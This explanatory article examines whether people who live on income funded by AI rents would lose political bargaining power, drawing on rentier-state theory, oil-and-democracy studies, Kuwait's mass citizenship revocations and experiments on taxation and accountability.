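# Political dependence of citizens whose income comes from AI rents

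## The claim that people living on AI income would lose political power

People are politically dependent when they live on income that someone else can reduce or stop, and have little to withhold in return. The idea entered the debate on artificial intelligence because, if AI systems take over most paid work, many people may come to live on payments instead of wages. A government could fund these payments by taxing or owning AI companies, or the companies could make them directly. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every member of a society. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that no country has adopted a UBI permanently, but that near-full automation may make some form of it necessary.

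Most arguments about UBI concern its cost and its effect on people's willingness to work. Less has been written about whether people who no longer earn wages could still have the power to hold governments and companies accountable.

AI income is largely rent, which in economics means income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in use. The resource's owner earns it by controlling something scarce. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and $30 would be enough to keep the well running and satisfy its investors, the other $40 is rent. AI rents are profits above a normal return that come from controlling advanced AI, its chips or its data centres. For example, a company with the only model able to do a certain job can charge far more than the model costs to run.

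A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work. Saudi Arabia is the usual example, with oil supplying about 75% of state revenue, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). *The Intelligence Curse* also classes Norway as a rentier state, although by its own figures oil supplies only about 30% of Norwegian revenue.

### The argument, premise by premise

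Shapira (2017) made an early version of this claim in *Universal Basic Income and the Threat of Tyranny*, an essay in the online magazine Quillette. Shapira argued that, historically, states tend to grant citizens rights when their economies rest on small contributions from many people, but tend not to when they live off a resource that a few people can guard. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich on industry and became democracies, while Qatar and Angola grew rich on natural resources and did not. Shapira concluded that a basic income "makes the citizens unnecessary to the government".

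Drago and Laine, who write about the social effects of AI, gave the argument its current form. Laine had argued in December 2024 that AI able to replace labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people. Drago, in an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, then supplied the name. It plays on the "resource curse", the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse by their ordinary citizens. (The political resource curse is the narrower claim that such wealth makes governments less democratic or less accountable.) Put as premises, the argument runs:

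1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need those people's work and taxes.
2. AI that can do most jobs removes that need.
3. Payments to people without work replace their income, but not the leverage that came with earning it.
4. People who live on a payment that others can stop have a reason to obey whoever can stop it.

If all four hold, a population could be comfortable and still have lost most of its say.

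The need for people's work is one source of bargaining power, meaning citizens' ability to withhold or impose something that would harm a government or company. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry, though it earns them nothing, because an engineer who leaves for a competitor costs them a good deal. They think states similarly build schools and courts because productive citizens pay more tax. They add that powerful organisations also have reason to care about people because people can remove them from power by voting or revolt.

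*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) examines how humans might lose influence without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that states have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and also for everyday compliance, since no government could collect taxes or keep order by force alone. It suggests that these unspoken pressures may do more than elections to keep a state responsive. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei likewise describes democracy as "ultimately backstopped" by the fact that the economy cannot run without the population, and worries that the implicit social contract may stop working once that is no longer true. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that would be among the recipients of AI rents.

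AI would most clearly remove the state's need for its citizens through its effect on tax revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue. Drago and Laine expect that share to climb as AI companies grow and wages shrink, until the public finances of rich democracies resemble those of oil producers. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, doubts in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that states would collect the tax at all. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages and buys food and clothing, and the state taxes it at several points. If it converts the factory to build robots that farm its land and run its house, there are no sales left to tax. This scenario should be treated only as Carvalho presents it, as part of a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for.

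The writers disagree about the main danger. Carvalho, and Drago and Laine, worry mainly that the payments will never arrive. They argue that elites who do not need workers have no motive to fund a basic income, and that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for one might fall behind its rivals. Shapira, and Kulveit and colleagues, are more concerned about what happens if the payments do arrive. When a government distributes AI wealth to people who used to support it through their taxes, economic leverage shifts from citizens to the state. Both fears rest on the first two premises, but they call for different remedies. A legal guarantee of payment would do a great deal to stop an official from punishing a critic, but it would do little if the state had no revenue.

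That official's power depends on discretion, the freedom to change, delay or stop a payment without breaking a rule. A caseworker has a lot of discretion if they may suspend a benefit whenever a claimant's search for work seems half-hearted. Officials have much less over an entitlement, a payment that a person can claim by law once they meet stated conditions, such as a state pension that starts at a fixed age. Most payments fall between the two, and legislators can rewrite even an entitlement. In Shapira's account, this might start with taking basic income away from Nazis and terrorists. Few working voters would object, and they might then take it away from other people they disliked.

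### What a strike would cost the state

Workers have less leverage over a state that gets less of its revenue from taxing their wages. Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on wages, and half its workers strike for a year. If the strikers pay the same tax as the average worker, the state loses 40. A second state also raises 100, but only 10 comes from taxes on wages and the rest comes from AI companies. The same strike would cost it 5. Even if all its workers went on strike, it would lose only 10, a quarter of what the first state loses when half its workers strike.

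The real gap is probably wider, because a long strike in a wage economy also shuts factories and shops, which reduces taxes on profits and sales, whereas automated production would continue. Recipients of an income guarantee who have no jobs have no work to withhold. If the guarantee cost the AI-funded state 50 a year, the government would save 5 by cutting off one recipient in ten, the same amount it would lose if half of its remaining workers struck.

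Shapira makes the same comparison for uprisings, arguing that tens of thousands of people can paralyse an industrial economy, while millions in an oil state would only be a nuisance to a heartless regime. This goes too far even as arithmetic, because equal shares are a simplification. In a heavily automated economy, the few people who still keep the power stations and data centres running might have more leverage than any striker today, but everyone else would lack that leverage. Whether oil states support the comparison is a separate and much disputed question.

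### Powers that do not come from work

A strike is only one of the things citizens can do. They can also vote, sue, protest, own things and refuse to fight.

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter pays tax. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the problem, which would make little sense if people without wages had no power as voters. Shapira is less hopeful, and expects a working minority to resist when non-workers vote themselves a larger income, perhaps even by taking away their right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible decline in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for guidance on what to legislate and how to draft it, and voters find the resulting laws increasingly hard to judge.

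Courts can order a ministry to pay what it legally owes. This may help someone who has lost a payment more than a vote would, because one claimant can win without other people's support, but the judgment works only if officials carry it out.

Protest and military service give citizens power because governments have needed soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. Autonomous weapons would weaken that check, and Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it begins. There is already some evidence for the claim about surveillance. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases helped to quell it.

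Ownership could grow while the others shrink. People who hold shares receive dividends and may have a say in how a company behaves, and several proposals would spread such holdings across the public. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, imagine an extreme version that gives each citizen some valuable equipment fitted with a "kill switch", so that people could turn off machines much as strikers withdraw their labour. They present it as an illustration and acknowledge the dangers of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. Still, the example shows a limit of an ordinary basic income, which gives recipients nothing to switch off.

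The argument that people living on AI income would lose political power depends on two claims: that they could no longer strike effectively, and that votes and courts work only because the economy needs the people who use them. Amodei and Kulveit et al. both believe something close to the second claim, mainly because mass democracy and mass employment developed together. That history fits the claim, but it also fits the view that democratic institutions, once established, can survive the conditions that produced them.

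### People whom states support already

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Their best evidence is that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market does not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the old. Those payments would be hard to explain if governments cared only about people's usefulness to the economy.

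Trammell and Ho also suggest how support for people who produce nothing could last, though they do not claim that it must. When one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat, since their taxes fund the courts that enforce the debt. Each keeps paying to avoid the same treatment. Trammell and Ho compare this arrangement with a world in which robot owners all give to the poor because each refuses to deal with owners who don't. A shock or a renegotiation among the rich could end that giving, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

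The example of pensioners is good evidence against the crude version of the argument but weaker evidence against the careful version. The workers who support pensioners are their children, expect to grow old themselves, and mostly think pensions are earned. None of this has to be true when most people receive support and a few firms and their owners pay for it.

The Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a British organisation, answered Shapira's essay on different grounds, denying that a basic income would produce a nation of non-workers. It argued that Alaska's annual oil dividend had increased employment, and that a scheme that replaced means-tested benefits would let people keep more of what they earned. It added that more people would pay income tax if the government funded the scheme by cutting tax-free allowances, and cited research linking the payment of income tax to voting by conviction.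 This is a strong reply to an essay about basic income in 2017, but it does not carry over to the AI case, where people are out of work because employers have no use for them, and better incentives would not change that.

### The power to refuse

Supporters of basic income have long held that it gives people more power. Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, a chapter drawn from their 2017 book, stress that each person would receive the money individually, whatever their other income and with no duty to seek work. People would keep the payment whether they took a job or turned it down, so they could more easily do either. A woman with low earnings would gain more control over household spending and could more easily leave the household. They add that a payment to everyone gives officials much less room than means-tested benefits do for favouritism and clientelism, the exchange of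 benefits for political support.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that freedom depends on being able to refuse. Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, describes a traveller who returns home to Nevada and finds that casinos own all the land. The traveller can leave any casino, but only for another, and must serve some owner in order to eat. Widerquist argues that people without property are in the same position, and that a choice of masters does not make them free. In Widerquist's account, freedom requires what *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income* calls the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people, and only an unconditional income large enough to live on secures that power.

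Widerquist's *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal* defends basic income as a check on ruling majorities, which are fallible and sometimes oppressive, and as a help to workers who want to form unions and strike. Two critics on the left, Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk, reply that a basic income able to do this would threaten the rich so plainly that they would block it, and that unions have to come first. Widerquist answers that if the rich can see the threat in a basic income, they can see it in unions too.

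The theory has a gap when applied to people who live on AI rents. Refusing a job puts pressure on an employer who needs someone to do the work. If a machine can do it for less, refusing still spares the worker a bad job but no longer puts pressure on the employer. The recipient also now depends on a payer, and there may be only one, whereas the traveller in Widerquist's example can try another casino. Supporters can fairly answer that they proposed an unconditional payment, which no one could withdraw for disobedience. The two sides disagree about whether a government would keep it unconditional once most of its citizens had little to withhold.

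Philip Pettit's work explains why it matters that AI income could be withdrawn, even while the money keeps coming. Pettit is the leading modern exponent of republicanism, a philosophical tradition that goes back to Rome and treats freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when someone else holds arbitrary power over their choices, whether or not that person ever uses it. In the standard example, which Pettit (2026) restates in *Domination and Subordination*, the slave of a kindly master is unfree however much latitude the master allows, because that latitude depends on the master's wishes and no law secures it. Domination comes in degrees, and any degree of it reduces a person's freedom. Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to much of this view, argued in 2023 against the role that republicans give this kind of freedom in deciding what the state should do for its citizens.

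On Pettit's view, an income guarantee frees a worker from a boss who could have ruined them, but it may also make them dependent on an agency that could do the same. A recipient who keeps quiet at a public meeting because an official could stop their next payment has already lost some political power, even if they have never missed a payment. Records of suspended payments would not show this loss.

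## Oil states: does income from rents weaken democracy?

Oil states are the main evidence that a government can stop answering to its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes. Most studies find that oil money has helped authoritarian governments stay in power, at least since about 1980. There is much less evidence that oil money turns established democracies into autocracies, which is closer to what the writers on AI fear.

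### Rentier-state theory

Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, writing mainly about Iran. He applied it to states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns, or governments" (Michael Ross, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, 2013). In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent directly to the government and only a few people take part in producing it, while the rest spend it or distribute it. A country of small coffee farmers would not qualify, however scarce its coffee, because the money would reach the farmers before the government could tax it. Both writers argued that a government with this kind of income need not raise taxes, so it answers less to its citizens and has less reason to spend the money on developing the economy.

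Giacomo Luciani, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Beblawi, thought that when a state hands out money it earned abroad, each unhappy citizen does better by seeking a larger share than by organizing with others. People who pay for their government, by contrast, have a reason to band together and demand a say over the budget. On this account, a population that lives on state handouts could become politically weak without anyone threatening it.

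Ross tested these ideas in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Ross offered three explanations.

The rentier effect begins when oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes. The government can also spend more on patronage and public services to win over people who might otherwise oppose it. Some governments also use the money to keep independent associations from forming.

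The repression effect is the use of oil revenue to control people whom the money does not win over. The revenue pays for police, intelligence services and soldiers, and helps keep them loyal if there is an uprising.

The modernisation effect is slower and comes from changes in the work people do. When a country grows rich through industry, people move into factories and offices, stay at school longer and take up specialised jobs. They get better at organising and become harder to replace. Oil can make a country rich while employing very few people, so its citizens may have higher incomes without gaining the bargaining power of an industrial workforce.

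The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), calls the cross-country correlations behind the rentier effect "somewhat fragile", perhaps because the data are poor. Many governments hide or misreport their oil revenue. Experiments on how citizens react to taxes and windfalls test the idea more directly. Other theorists think oil changes what rulers want as well as what they can afford. Control of a state is worth more when the state owns the oil, so its rulers try harder to keep it.

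### The dispute over two centuries of data

A correlation between oil and autocracy does not show that oil causes autocracy. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, might have remained monarchies without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to settle the question in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data on 163 countries from as early as 1800.

Haber and Menaldo used country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own average over time. This removes the influence of anything about a country that never changes, such as its location or colonial past. For example, they could test whether Venezuela was less democratic in the years when it had more oil income, rather than whether it was less democratic than Portugal. They measured democracy with the Polity score, which rates how openly people compete for office and how far institutions constrain the leader.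 They found no evidence that oil income weakens democracy, and their main estimate even linked more oil income to more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. Eight fit the pattern of resource income weakening democracy, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of the two centuries. The first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person in a year was Mexico, in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Even where there was oil, foreign companies kept most of the rents until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on it. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of oil profits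 at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. Rentier theory is about governments that hold the rents, so it predicts little about the years before the 1970s.

They also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 over thirty years, while the average score of countries without oil rises from 40 to 65. Compared with its own past, oil seems to have helped the state's democracy, but the state has fallen further behind countries without oil. In the real data, oil states likewise became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

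Andersen and Ross then kept Haber and Menaldo's model, including the fixed effects, and let the effect of oil change at some point around 1980. When they placed the change in 1982 or later, the overall effect of oil on democracy after that date was negative and statistically significant. Simple counts show the same pattern. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers.

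The estimated effect is fairly small and depends on the choice of year. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over the next five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross think the true effect on autocracies is larger, because the model averages autocracies with democracies, where they believe oil has no average effect. They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause.

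*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent, 2016) disputed the post-1980 result. It followed 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, allowed the effect of oil to differ between countries, and found no robust long-run effect on Polity scores, civil liberties or political rights. However, the method requires scores that change over time, so the Polity tests excluded nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Blanco and colleagues note that keeping these countries would only have shrunk the average effect, which is true of a method that compares each country with itself. But the theory predicts that oil-rich autocracies will stay unchanged while much of the world democratises, and this design cannot count such cases as evidence.

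Haber and Menaldo's work has a similar problem. Ross reports that Wright and colleagues showed in 2015 that a critical part of the work left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become a democracy. Wright and colleagues also found that oil deterred democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979, which supports Andersen and Ross's view of the timing.

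Anar Ahmadov pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy overall. Ross calls this effect "nontrivial", while Blanco and colleagues call it small. It was somewhat more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, but positive in Latin America. Thad Dunning's explanation for Latin America is that the rich in very unequal countries have less reason to fear that a democracy would seize their wealth if it can fund itself from oil.

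Ross thinks that if autocracy affects oil production, the resulting bias would hide oil's harm to democracy, because companies explore less in badly governed countries. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. A more serious objection is that oil raises incomes, and richer countries are more likely to be democratic. Michael Herb argued in 2005 that this benefit may cancel out the harm. Alexeev and Conrad later estimated both effects and concluded that the harm is larger.

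### What happens when oil production falls

In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. They tracked each country's democracy score from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it. The scores come from the Varieties of Democracy project, whose index runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association.

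Before the peak, the countries' scores followed the general trend among oil producers. The scores then rose, and 15 years after the peak they were about 9 percentage points above that trend, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 15 points. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic on this measure.

| Countries | Number | Rise in democracy score after 15 years |
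|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | about 9 points |
| Peaked before 1980 | 14 | about 8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Peaked after 1980 | 22 | about 13 points |
| Peaked after 1980, over 20 barrels per person a year | 6 | about 20 points |

For scale, Denmark and Chile were 13 points apart in 2019. The estimate for the six large producers is very uncertain, and their lead over smaller producers could be due to chance.

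The changes after the peaks fit the rentier effect. Government revenue began to fall within a year or so, and after ten years it was down by about 10 percentage points of GDP. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, and repression fell sharply after a decade.

The study compares the same countries before and after their oil production peaked, so it deals well with the objection that oil states were always different. Coincidence is harder to rule out, because 13 of the peaks occurred around the time of a coup, war or other upheaval. Gaddafi, for example, seized power in Libya the year before its production peaked. The main result held when Andersen and colleagues excluded all 13 countries. The study is also limited by measuring production in barrels, since rising prices can keep a country's revenue up after its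 production peaks.

The figure of 33 out of 36 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because Andersen and colleagues removed each country's average score and the general trend among oil producers before counting. A country could therefore gain on this measure without becoming a democracy. Oman is among the largest gainers, and its sultan still holds most of the power. Andersen and colleagues also compared the countries that peaked after 1980 with countries that have no oil. They found that the oil producers had been losing ground until the peak, after which their relative decline stopped.

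### Autocracies and established democracies

Most of this evidence is about autocracies that stayed autocratic. Ross observed in 2015 that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960.

In countries that were already democracies, some researchers have found that oil makes democracy more stable, and others that it makes no difference. A few think the effect depends on the country, and that oil may stabilize a rich democracy with strong institutions but help bring down a poor one with weak institutions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

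Studies within countries suggest a less dramatic kind of harm. Ross reviews seven such studies from Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States. In all seven, windfalls helped local officials stay in office. In Brazil, Brollo and colleagues found that when federal transfers to a town rose by 10%, the corruption auditors uncovered rose by 10 to 12 percentage points and candidates for mayor became less educated. Monteiro and Ferraz found that oil money protected incumbents in Brazilian towns for only one election. Voters in these places could still remove their leaders, though it seems to have become harder. None of the seven studies shows a national democracy turning into an autocracy.

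### Kuwait

Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil and charges its citizens no income tax. It gives them free health care and schooling, helps them with housing, and employs most of those who work. From 1963 these citizens elected a National Assembly whose members, as Near East University's *Stateless In Kuwait* notes, had real autonomy and powers. Members could question ministers and force them from office, and no other Gulf monarchy had an elected parliament as strong. The simplest version of rentier theory would instead predict that citizens supported this way have almost no say. Still, Kuwait was never a full democracy, because the emir chose the prime minister, and emirs suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986.

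Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* recounts that in a speech to the assembly four days later, he accused it and the government of together harming the country, particularly by altering "the Kuwaiti identity" through their handling of citizenship. He dissolved the assembly on 15 February 2024 after one of its members answered his criticism. The official reason was the assembly's "offensive, undisciplined language", according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2024*. Kuwaitis elected a new assembly that spring, but in May the emir dissolved it too and suspended parts of the constitution for four years.

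Oil cannot explain why the emir closed the assembly when he did, because Kuwait had relied on oil income for all of the assembly's sixty years. It may help explain why he could close it so easily, since his government's revenue did not depend on taxpayers' consent.

Mass revocations of citizenship began in the same months. On 4 March 2024 the government took citizenship from 11 people, including Hakim al-Mutairi, the founder of an Islamist party, who was living in Turkey. It soon moved on to much larger groups. The interior ministry says it is correcting fraud, such as invented tribal ancestry and false claims of residence. But at least 26,000 of those affected are women who became Kuwaiti by marriage, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*. Middle East Eye reports that widows and divorcees may make up as many as two-thirds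 of the total. Kuwait forbids dual nationality, so the women had given up their earlier citizenship, and losing the Kuwaiti one left them stateless.

There is no reliable total for citizenship revocations in Kuwait, because the government stopped regularly announcing figures in September 2025. A year later, Stockwood's *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (2026), written for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, put the number at about 70,000 people, or 250,000 to 300,000 with their dependants. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) puts the number of citizens at about 1.5 million, so between a sixth and a fifth of them may have been affected. The range that includes dependants is rough, and ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) attributes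 it to one Kuwaiti academic.

Stockwood describes how Kuwaitis who lose their nationality, and their dependants, lose access to banking, education, health care, social support, jobs and pensions once they have no valid identity document. Many first learn that they have lost their nationality from lists of names in a newspaper. The government has made exceptions for some foreign wives, who could keep their jobs or businesses, and gave people who had gained citizenship for "outstanding services" a four-month grace period. During that period they could keep their housing and go on working, though not as supervisors, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *Kuwait Grants Grace Period for People with Revoked Citizenship*.

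A Kuwaiti's benefits can be insecure even when the officials who pay them have no right to withhold them, because the cabinet and the emir can revoke the citizenship on which the benefits depend. No caseworker then needs to find a reason to stop a pension or cancel a housing loan. The government loses no income tax when it revokes someone's citizenship, and it may save the money it spent on that person's benefits.

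People who lose their Kuwaiti citizenship have little chance of getting a judge to hear their case. A lower court ruled in favour of 19 members of one family, but the appeals court struck out the ruling and held that courts have no jurisdiction over citizenship (Al-Enezi, Kuwait Times). In March 2025 the cabinet set up a committee to hear grievances. The committee answers to the cabinet, which appoints its members and decides their pay (Arab Times, *Kuwait Cabinet approves grievance committee for citizenship revocation cases*, 2025). It received 14,360 grievances in about its first ten days (Arab Times, *Over 14,000 file appeals on Kuwaiti citizenship revocations*, 2025). Decree-Law 52, issued in spring 2026, made decisions on nationality "acts of sovereignty" that no court may review (IMI Daily, *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office*).

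Most of those affected seem to have lost their citizenship because of how they acquired it, and few were known for opposing the government. But critics have lost theirs too. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri* reports that the authorities seized the family's assets a week before revoking their citizenship. A source close to the family told the centre that the interior minister had threatened the father with revocation five times unless he silenced his son. According to the centre's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*, another critic, Al-Hussainan, delivered an appeal for justice to the Kuwaiti embassy in London on 28 July 2026 and learned that evening that she had also lost her citizenship. These accounts come from a campaigning organisation and, in the Al-Kathiri case,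 from an unnamed source. Even if the minister did not make the threats, anyone in Kuwait who hears these accounts has a reason to keep quiet.

Decree-Law 52 now lets the government revoke the nationality of Kuwaitis by origin, meaning those whose families had settled in the country by 1920, as well as of naturalised citizens. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), naturalised citizens and their descendants can no longer vote or stand for election, so they would remain excluded even if the assembly returned. Wealth did not protect the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, who was among the 415 people named in The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026), published in October. The official gazette listed another 33 people in early December, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

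## Experiments on whether citizens watch tax money more closely than windfalls

Rentier theory assumes that people who pay little tax watch their government less closely. Comparisons between countries cannot easily test this, because oil money also helps governments buy off or repress their critics. Researchers have therefore run experiments on how people respond to taxes and to windfalls, meaning money a government receives without taxing its citizens, such as oil income, foreign aid or grants from the central government.

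Taxes seem to make people a little more watchful, though some experiments found no effect. People also care a good deal about windfalls.

Citizens may watch tax money more closely than windfalls for several reasons. People usually mind losing money they have held more than missing out on the same amount, so the theft of their taxes may anger them more than the theft of oil income. They also learn from a tax bill that the government has money to spend. And people who can refuse to pay a tax have something to bargain with.

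### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes one of the first experiments, which took place in 2010 in Blora, a poor Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers visited 1,863 adults at home in the three months before a district election. The windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah, about $1, for taking part. The tax group earned 14,000 rupiah and then gave back 4,000 as a pretend tax, so both groups kept the same amount. The canvassers then used banknotes to illustrate the district budget, showing the tax group that 40% came from taxes and the windfall group that 80% came from central grants, oil money and other windfalls.

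Afterwards, 81% of the taxed group said they were interested in learning how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of the windfall group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about half as large as the gap between people who had finished primary school and those who had not.

Paler also measured behavior by giving everyone a postcard on which they could say either that they were satisfied with the district government or that it should do a better job. They had to take it to a mailbox, on average ten minutes' walk away. The tax made no difference to how many people did so (79% of the windfall group and 78% of the taxed group). It made the postcards more critical only among people who had not heard how the district spent its budget. Among them, the margin of critical over satisfied postcards was 6 percentage points higher in the taxed group than in the windfall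 group.

Half of each group learned that about 30% of the budget went on programmes and services for citizens, when most people had guessed about 55%. This information raised interest in monitoring the budget by 7 points in the windfall group and 8 points in the taxed group, more than the tax itself did. After hearing it, 86% of each group were dissatisfied with how the district managed its money, so people who had paid nothing were no more forgiving of waste than those who had been taxed.

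The taxed group was about 4 points more likely to say the budget belonged to citizens and not to the district government. But they did not feel any more powerful. Among them, 76% thought people could get the district government to do what they wanted, compared with 78% of the windfall group. Paler found little sign that people felt the 4,000 rupiah as a loss, and thinks that what mattered was their new belief about how much of the budget came from taxes.

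### Earned money and taxed money

The political scientist Lucy Martin found a clearer effect in laboratory games in Uganda. Taxation made players 12% more willing to punish a leader who treated them badly, and 30% more willing in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. But the players had not worked for the money they paid in tax, whereas most taxpayers have.

Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, tested whether this matters with 739 Americans recruited online. Each played a "citizen" paired with a "leader". Both sorted pictures for five minutes and kept $1, and the leader then controlled a shared pot of $2. Any money the leader invested grew by half, and the two players split it equally. The leader kept whatever they didn't invest. Citizens decided in advance which of the leader's choices they would punish. Punishing cost the citizen 5 cents and the leader 50 cents.

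The pot was either a gift from the experimenter or earned by the players. It went either straight to the leader or first to the players, who then paid half of their income in tax. When the pot was a gift that went straight to the leader, the highest investment that citizens would still punish averaged 30% of the pot. When the players earned the money and paid tax, the average was 37%. The difference is 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) and narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

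Earning the money without paying it as tax raised willingness to punish by only 0.04 standard deviations, and taxing a gift raised it by 0.13. Either result could easily be due to chance. Sjursen concludes that taxation makes people more willing to punish when they have both earned and held the money. This may be right, but the sample is too small to tell an effect of 0.13 from one of 0.19. Leaders also invested about as much of the pot when citizens had paid for it as when it was a gift, so citizens gained little from being more willing to punish.

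### A real tax in Congo

The best evidence that a tax can change what people do comes from Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the provincial government lost a diamond-rich territory and with it 40% of its revenue. The next year it sent collectors door to door for a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household.

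*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) compares taxed and untaxed areas across 356 neighbourhoods, using the fact that the government chose at random which ones collectors would visit first. The final survey covered 2,913 property owners. The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. To measure political participation, Weigel invited owners to town hall meetings with provincial officials and gave them anonymous forms for evaluating the government, which they had to take to a box in the city centre. Including travel and lost time, taking part cost people about a day's household income.

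In the taxed neighbourhoods, the attendance rate at the meetings was 4.5 percentage points higher and the return rate for the forms was 2.4 points higher, both increases of about a quarter. These differences appeared an average of eight months after the collectors' visit and showed no sign of fading.

People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than neighbours who had not, which is hard to explain if people were trying to protect money they had already paid. Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or more say in government in return for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion in the neighbourhood, and asked why people should pay. Weigel thinks bargaining best explains the results. The campaign also persuaded people that the province had more money and wasted less of it, which may have made taking part seem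 more worthwhile.

Weigel compared people whom a government tried to tax with people whom it did not try to tax. This comparison does not show how either group would have responded to news of a windfall.

### Whether people feel that the money is theirs

In experiments in Ghana and Uganda, citizens were no more willing to monitor tax revenue than oil or aid revenue. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019), in *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, told representative samples in both countries about government revenue from taxes, oil or aid, then offered them ways to monitor how the government spent it. An earlier version, *Taxation without representation*, reports that about half of the participants signed petitions and donated money for this purpose, whichever source they had heard about.

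De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that many taxes in Ghana and Uganda are hard to see, because value-added tax is included in the price of goods. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) develops this point and argues that such taxes may create much less public pressure than taxes people pay directly. The second reason is that many Ghanaians and Ugandans already feel that all public money is theirs.

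De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) develop this second idea into a theory in *Owning It*. They argue that people hold a government to account when they feel that its budget belongs to them, wherever the money came from. This feeling, which they call psychological ownership, can differ from legal ownership. An employee may feel that a work computer is hers even though the company owns it. People who feel they own a budget expect to benefit from it, so they are angrier when officials waste it. Paying tax is one way to acquire this feeling, but if there are others, a state funded by oil could face as much scrutiny as one funded by taxes.

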